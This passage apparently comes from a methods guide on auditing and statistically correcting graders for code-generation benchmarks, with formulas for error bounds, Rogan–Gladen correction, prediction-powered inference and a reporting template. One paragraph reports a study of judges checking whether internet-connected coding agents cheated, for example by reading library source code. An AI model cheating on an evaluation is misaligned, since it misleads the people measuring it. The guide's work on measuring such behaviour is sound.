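The zero in the table is an assumption, because Yu and colleagues re-graded only patches that had passed. If 20 of the 106 rejected patches were correct, the agent would have failed 169 tasks and the 44% would become 49%, but the 21% would stay the same.

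### How many programs to read

An audit can find no errors even when the grader makes some. If the grader is wrong on a share p of programs, the chance of finding no error in 100 random ones is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is 2.95%, so a clean audit of 100 programs still allows an error rate of about 3%. For any clean audit of more than about 30 programs, dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same limit as the exact calculation.

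When the audit does find errors, the Wilson interval gives the plausible range:

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the share observed, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Audit | Observed | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| No errors in 100 programs | 0% | up to 3% |
| No errors in 300 programs | 0% | up to 1% |
| 4 errors in 216, as when LeetCode re-judged the repairs in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* | 1.9% | 0.7 to 4.7% |
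| Right verdict on 37 of 40, as in Sun and colleagues' check of CodeQL | 92.5% | 80 to 97% |

After an auditor checks 40 programs, the grader's error rate could still be 20%. The auditor needs about 430 programs from each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting that the grader's error rate is 5% for one and 10% for the other.

These calculations assume independent programs. Farrag's 533 MBPP reference solutions were copies of only 91 distinct programs, and 8 faulty ones appeared 46 times. Treating them as 533 separate cases would make the range much too narrow. The same problem arises when a model answers each task many times and one bad test causes all the answers to a task to be graded wrongly.

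### Looking only where something seems wrong

Reading only suspicious cases finds faults efficiently but gives a poor estimate of how common they are. OpenAI's audits had this limitation, as did *RTL-BenchMT* (2026), which examined hardware-design tasks that every model kept failing. Examining such tasks can reveal overly strict tests but not weak ones, because weak tests let incorrect programs pass.

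Auditing only an analyzer's alerts can reveal false alarms but not missed vulnerabilities. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) had an expert review flagged code and found that 82% of CodeQL's alerts and 74% of Semgrep's were real, but the review did not cover weaknesses that neither tool flagged. For *SecDrift* (2026), two researchers read 90 programs from six categories in which the analyzers had raised no alerts. Of the 15 programs that could have allowed cross-site scripting, where an attacker plants code in a web page, 14 were vulnerable. In each of two other categories, all 15 programs were secure, so no single correction would have suited every category.

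Wu and colleagues audited 877 patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The projects' complete test suites showed that 68 were wrong. An automated comparison with the reference solutions flagged 260 patches as suspicious but missed 23 of the 68 known to be wrong. People examined 77 of the flagged patches and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. Between 29% and 95% of the flagged patches could therefore be wrong, depending on how many of the uncertain ones are, and that is before accounting for sampling error. This range doesn't apply to the 617 patches that weren't flagged.

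Buchanan and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested their tool for finding faulty tasks. They took 34 random tasks from a new benchmark, and people reviewed all of them instead of only the 14 that the tool had flagged. The reviewers confirmed 12 of the 14 and also found faults that the tool had missed, including a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible answers.

### Models as auditors

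A model that takes part in the experiment should not also audit the grader, because it may misread a task the same way twice. A model's help in building the benchmark could also bias the results. *GateTruth* discloses that its reference materials came partly from Claude models and that one of the seven models it tested is a Claude model. It reports no evidence of a bias and states that the direction of any bias is unknown.

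Using several models as judges does not settle every question either. Yang and colleagues had nine judges from three model families check for cheating by agents with internet access. For the three stronger agents, the judges disagreed on 40 to 57% of tasks. When one agent read the source code of libraries that the original program uses, five judges called it cheating and four did not. In *SoK* (2026), a study of secure code generation, two automated judges disagreed on 19.5% of labels, and 54% of cases needed a third judge.

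Models can still do much of the searching if their findings don't rest on their opinion. *TestJack* requires an automated auditor to support each serious finding with a test that fails on the suspect program. The auditor should also confirm that the test passes on an independent trusted solution. A person can then check the finding by running the test.

### A case in which every solution has a label

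*QTestBench* (Terki, Innan et al., 2026) audited tests that language models wrote for quantum programs. The outputs of these programs vary at random, so a test must allow some tolerance. Five models wrote tests for 18 tasks from two benchmarks. The benchmarks' own checkers labelled every candidate solution correct, wrong or unknown. Terki and colleagues dropped the unknown ones, ran the tests on the rest and compared the tests' verdicts with the checkers' labels.

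On one task, DeepSeek V3.2's tests checked only that the program contained the right functions and never ran it, so wrong programs passed. GPT-5.4's tests for the same task allowed a difference of only 0.0001 between numbers, and they rejected a human solution that the checker accepted.

Terki and colleagues used three sets of solutions: the trusted reference alone, programs written by models, and mutants that the checker had confirmed as wrong. For the ten tasks in Qiskit, IBM's toolkit for quantum programming, the models' programs included 119 correct and 80 wrong ones, but three tasks had no wrong ones. The share of wrong programs caught is undefined for those three, and recording it as zero would have unfairly lowered the tests' score. The mutants supplied wrong programs for these tasks.

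An audit needs separate figures for how often a grader accepts correct programs and how often it rejects wrong ones. On the tasks in PennyLane, another quantum toolkit, Gemini 3 Pro's tests accepted 96% of correct solutions and caught 67% of mutants, while Claude Opus 4.6's tests accepted 88% and caught 83%. Which tests are better depends on whether it is worse to reject a correct program or to accept a wrong one.

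Two choices make the results look better than they should. Each task had at most three mutants, and one kind returned nothing, which is easy to catch. For the PennyLane tasks, Terki and colleagues also used the human submission that passed the most model-written tests as the trusted solution, which raises the acceptance figures. An auditor should choose the trusted solution before running the tests under audit.

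### What to record

Somebody who wants to repeat the audit needs more than the error rate. A useful record contains:

- the number of programs in each group, the sampling rule and the random seed
- every control solution, with the verdict it should get and the verdict it got
- the audited programs, the grader's logs, and the exact versions of the grader and its environment
- the instructions to reviewers, what they could see, and each reviewer's first label, before any discussion
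- the settled labels with reasons, including the disputed cases, and the full table of counts
- every model that helped to write tasks, tests or labels, and whether the experiment also tested it
- a log of defects in the grader

*Auditing the Audit* (2026) proposes a fixed form for entries in the defect log. Each entry records the defect's identifier and type, the date it was found, the results it affected, the scores before and after the repair, the repair with a test that would catch the defect if it returned, and anything still unfixed. It also records whether the auditors introduced the defect themselves, as they did with one defect in the study's own log.

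## Correcting and reporting results when the grader makes mistakes

An experimenter can use the error rates from an audit to estimate how many programs are correct, which usually differs from the number that passed.

### From the pass rate to the true rate

Medical screening has the same problem. A screening test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones, so the share of positive results is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen (1978) worked out how to adjust for these errors in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*.

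For a code grader, let θ be the true share of correct programs, T the share of correct programs that the grader accepts, and F the share of wrong programs that it accepts. Every accepted program is either correct or wrong, so

observed pass rate = T × θ + F × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (observed pass rate − F) / (T − F)

Suppose 700 of 1,000 programs pass, and the grader accepts 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones. Then the fraction of correct programs is θ = (0.70 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.714, or about 714 programs. The grader rejected about 71 of these and accepted about 57 of the 286 wrong ones. These errors nearly cancel, so the raw pass rate of 70% is close to the true 71.4%.

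The same grader gives less accurate scores for other models. If 30% of a model's programs are correct, 41% pass, and if 95% are correct, 86.5% pass. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect grader overstates scores below a crossover point and understates them above it. The crossover is F / (F + 1 − T), where T is the share of correct programs that pass and F is the share of incorrect programs that pass. Here it is 67%.

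F must be the share of wrong programs that pass (57 of 286, or 20%). Using the share of passing programs that are wrong (57 of 700, or 8%) would give a true rate of 76% instead of the correct 71%. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* reports a false accept rate of 1.85%, but that is a share of accepted repairs, so it cannot be used as F.

### How precise the corrected rate is

The corrected rate is less certain than the raw one because T and F are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues combine the sources of uncertainty. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the 95% margin is

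1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² F(1 − F)/m₀ + θ² T(1 − T)/m₁ ) / (T − F)

where p is the pass rate over n programs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct programs used to measure F and T. With 10,000 programs and 100 labelled programs of each kind, the earlier 71% has a margin of about 7 points. Nearly all of it comes from the 200 labelled programs, so grading another 10,000 automatically would hardly help.

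The labelled programs should come from the model under test, not from mutants or reference solutions.

If the experimenter knows the error rates only roughly, reporting a range is more honest. With a pass rate of 70%, T between 85% and 95%, and F between 10% and 30%, the true rate could be from 62% to 80%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops an estimation method for graders whose error rates are known only within limits.

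The correction breaks down when T and F are close together. The faulty MBPP tests that never called their own assertions accepted everything, so T and F were both 100% and the formula divided by zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar failure in a system for monitoring customer transactions. The system's automated judge flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects, and no formula can recover defects from a judge that flags nothing.

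Even when a grader works, measuring its T and F may not be the best use of hand labels. Lee and colleagues compare this with using the same labels to estimate the true rate directly. For a grader that is equally good at recognising correct and wrong work, their condition implies that it must be right about 85% of the time before measuring T and F can give the better estimate. None of the seven judge models they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, met the condition.

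### Different error rates for different models

Suppose model A scores 70% and model B scores 62%. The grader accepts 90% of correct programs from either model, but it accepts 30% of A's wrong programs and only 5% of B's. This could happen if A's wrong programs are nearly correct and B's mostly crash. Correcting each score with the grader's error rates for that model gives (0.70 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 66.7% correct programs for A and (0.62 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 67.1% for B, so the grader's errors account for A's entire 8-point lead.

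Auditing only A and using its error rates for both models would make the comparison less accurate. B's corrected rate would be (0.62 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 53.3%, and A's false lead would grow to 13 points. The correction divides any gap between the models by T − F, a measure of grader quality known as Youden's J, so it also widens a gap caused by grader errors.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe example on MMLU-Pro biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that ended well below zero. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval that included the true difference but was too wide to be useful, from −64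 to +53 points. J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

The same thing happens with code. For 20 pairs of older and newer coding agents, Li found that correcting the newer agent's score with the judge's error rates on the older agent raised the comparison's average error against the test results from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Part of this increase may be noise, since the correction also magnifies sampling error in the measured rates. In 8 of 60 comparisons, the judge's uncorrected verdicts seemed to establish an improvement that the test results could not.

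A judge can also apply a standard that the benchmark doesn't use. In Li's experiment with customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point gap because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark doesn't score.

Some teams watch for drift by regrading a fixed set of labelled outputs from time to time. Li points out that this detects a change in the judge, such as an update by its provider, but cannot detect new errors the judge makes on a new agent's outputs.

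### When a ranking survives

If T and F are the same for every model, the ranking of the models stays correct even when every score is wrong. The measured gap between two models is the true gap times T − F. With T = 90% and F = 20%, as before, a true lead of 10 points appears as 7, and the experimenter needs roughly twice as many programs to detect it.

If the grader's error rates differ between models, it adds a false gap to their scores equal to the difference in F times the share of wrong programs, plus the difference in T times the share of correct ones. For models A and B, that is 25 points times one third, or about 8 points. The ranking reverses when the false gap favors the worse model and is larger than the true gap after grading errors have shrunk it.

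If both models were right 90% of the time, the same 25-point difference in F would add only 2.5 points, because there would be few wrong programs to accept. A 10-point difference in T would add 9. Among strong models, tests that reject valid solutions therefore threaten the ranking more than tests that let bugs through, unless the tests reject every model's valid solutions equally often.

A grader that is usually right can still rank models in the wrong order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that if a judge agrees with the true labels 95% of the time for every model, only gaps of more than 10 points are guaranteed to have the right direction. They also prove that the order can reverse completely. Suppose a judge marks yes-or-no questions against its own answers, and every model it grades correctly answers all the questions the judge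 gets right, plus some others. Each additional correct answer is marked wrong because it differs from the judge's, so the best model comes last. An experimenter risks a similar error by letting a weak model write the expected outputs for tests of stronger ones.

Grading errors are most likely to overturn a close lead. On SWE-bench Verified, Amazon's coding agent once led the agent devlo by 55% to 54.2%. Yu and colleagues found the two tied at 53.6% after regrading them with UTBoost's additional tests and repaired log parser. SWE-ABS's later, stricter tests moved every agent they were used to regrade.

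### Grading everything and labelling a sample

An experimenter can avoid measuring T and F by having people label a random sample of the programs being scored. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the sample to find the grader's average error, then remove that error from the pass rate over all programs:

estimate = pass rate − (false accepts − false rejects) / labelled programs

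Suppose a model writes 10,000 programs, the grader accepts 70%, and people label a sample of 200 programs. They find 30 false accepts and 8 false rejects. The grader's acceptance rate on the sample was therefore (30 − 8) / 200 = 11 points too high, so the corrected estimate is that 59% of the programs are correct.

The margin depends on how much the errors vary. Give each labelled program a 1 for a false accept, a −1 for a false reject and a 0 for a right verdict. The variance of these numbers is 38/200 − 0.11² = 0.178, and the 95% margin is

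1.96 × √( 0.178/200 + 0.70 × 0.30/10,000 ) = 0.059

or about 6 points. The 200 labels alone would have given a margin of 6.8 points, so this grader adds little.

With a better grader, the same 200 labels give a much more precise estimate. If people find 3 false accepts and 1 false reject among them, the estimate is 69%, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Hand labeling alone would need about 1,800 labels to be that precise.

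A poor grader can make the margin of error wider than it would be using the labels alone. With 50 false accepts and 30 false rejects, for example, the margin is 8.7 points. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this by weighting the grader's verdicts. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. For the sample with 30 false accepts and 8 false rejects, the best weight is about 0.64, which lowers the margin from 5.9 to 5.4 points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the grader is biased.

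*No Free Lunch* (2025) disputes the claim that the weighted method always does at least as well as the labels alone, because the method has to learn the weight from the same small labelled sample that it uses for the estimate. The method also gains little if the grader's verdicts correlate only weakly with the labels.

Dorner and colleagues show that when a language-model judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased correction can improve the estimate more than doubling the number of hand labels would. In their experiments, larger gains were rare and appeared only when strong models judged much weaker ones. A good test suite can exceed this limit, as in the example with four errors, because it doesn't have to solve the task itself.

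A judge helps even less when comparing two versions of one agent, because both tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, leaving little difference for the judge to detect. Li found that, with 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the interval by only 5%.

### Choosing between the two corrections

Prediction-powered inference needs labels for a sample of the programs whose score it corrects. The grader that accepts 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones understated the first model's score by 1.4 points. If a second model passes 41% of the time but is correct only 30% of the time, adding the same 1.4 points to its score would give an estimate of 42%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give the correct 30%, because the grader's acceptance rates, T and F, have not changed. Lee and colleagues therefore favour Rogan–Gladen when the labels come from an older dataset with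 a different share of correct answers.

But Fiedler and Li found that T and F often change between models. It is safer to label a random sample of each model's own programs and use the weighted form of prediction-powered inference, which does not assume constant error rates. This method is also more precise, according to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

Neither method gives reliable results when the grader is very bad. In Fiedler's biology example, the weighted method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its interval did not contain the true value.

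### Repeated programs and repeated runs

The margins above assume that the programs are independent, which ten programs for the same task are not.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for each of 100 tasks and half of the programs pass. Treating them as 1,000 independent programs gives a 95% margin of error of 3.1 percentage points. If the tasks' pass probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the correct margin is 6.2 points. If all ten programs for a task always pass or fail together, it is 9.8 points, the same as for 100 independent programs.

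The remedy is to average the programs for each task first and calculate the standard error from the 100 averages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general version, the clustered standard error, for groups of any size:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over tasks [ Σ over the task's programs (score − mean score) ]² )

On one reading-comprehension benchmark, where several questions share a passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. But *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that both ordinary and clustered intervals are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred items, and recommends a Bayesian model that treats each task as a group.

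Generating more programs per task soon stops reducing the variance of the score by much, while adding tasks keeps reducing it. In Miller's example, where task difficulty is evenly spread, a second answer per task cuts the variance by a third, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

Clustering also widens the margins on corrected scores. If the 10,000 programs came from 1,000 tasks and each task's ten programs passed or failed together, the margin would rise from 5.9 to about 6.5 points for the poorer grader and from 2.1 to about 3.4 for the better one. The better grader's margin grows more because the labels add less uncertainty there, so the tasks account for a larger share of it. The 200 labelled programs should come from 200 different tasks.

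Agents' scores also vary from run to run. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 points even at a temperature of 0, a setting that should make a model's choices predictable. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites their calculation that detecting a 2-point improvement on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

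Comparing two models task by task needs no additional runs and usually narrows the margin of error. If A scores 70% and B 62% on the same 500 tasks, the margin on their 8-point gap is 5.9 points when the scores are treated as independent. A task-by-task comparison reduces it to 4.1 points if the models' results have a correlation of 0.5. Leaderboards rarely include such a test. When *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of several models, a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

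### A reporting template

A report should give the raw and corrected results side by side. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a judge that decided whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The judge correctly classified 87.1% of matching pairs and 96.8% of non-matching pairs. With those rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects a raw match rate of 5% to 2% but leaves a raw rate of 20% unchanged, so a reader who saw only the raw rates could not tell which was accurate.

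Fiedler's checklist includes the type of correction, the source of the labels, the randomness that each interval covers, and the judge's error rates for each model. The template below adds the entries needed for a code grader. It is filled in for an invented experiment in which the grader made 30 false accepts and 8 false rejects among 200 labelled programs.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Meaning of "correct" | Does what the task asks for every input the task allows |
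| Programs | Model A, 1,000 tasks, ten programs each, none dropped |
| Grader | Hidden tests, with versions, time limits and control results published |
| Infrastructure errors | 40 programs, all graded again |
| Raw result | 7,000 of 10,000 accepted (70%) |
| Audit | 200 random programs from 200 tasks, two reviewers who did not see the verdicts |
| False accepts | 30 of 82 wrong programs (37%, plausible range 27 to 47%) |
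| False rejects | 8 of 118 correct programs (7%, plausible range 3 to 13%) |
| Corrected result | 59%, plus or minus 6 points, by prediction-powered inference with labels for this model |
| What the margin covers | Choice of tasks and of labelled programs, but not reviewers' mistakes |
| Disputed labels | 6, counted as wrong; counting them as correct gives 62% |
| Comparison | Model B, with its own audit: 61%, plus or minus 6 points; the gap of 2 points has a margin of about 8 |
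| Claim | A writes correct programs for tasks like these between 53 and 65% of the time; the data do not show which model is better |
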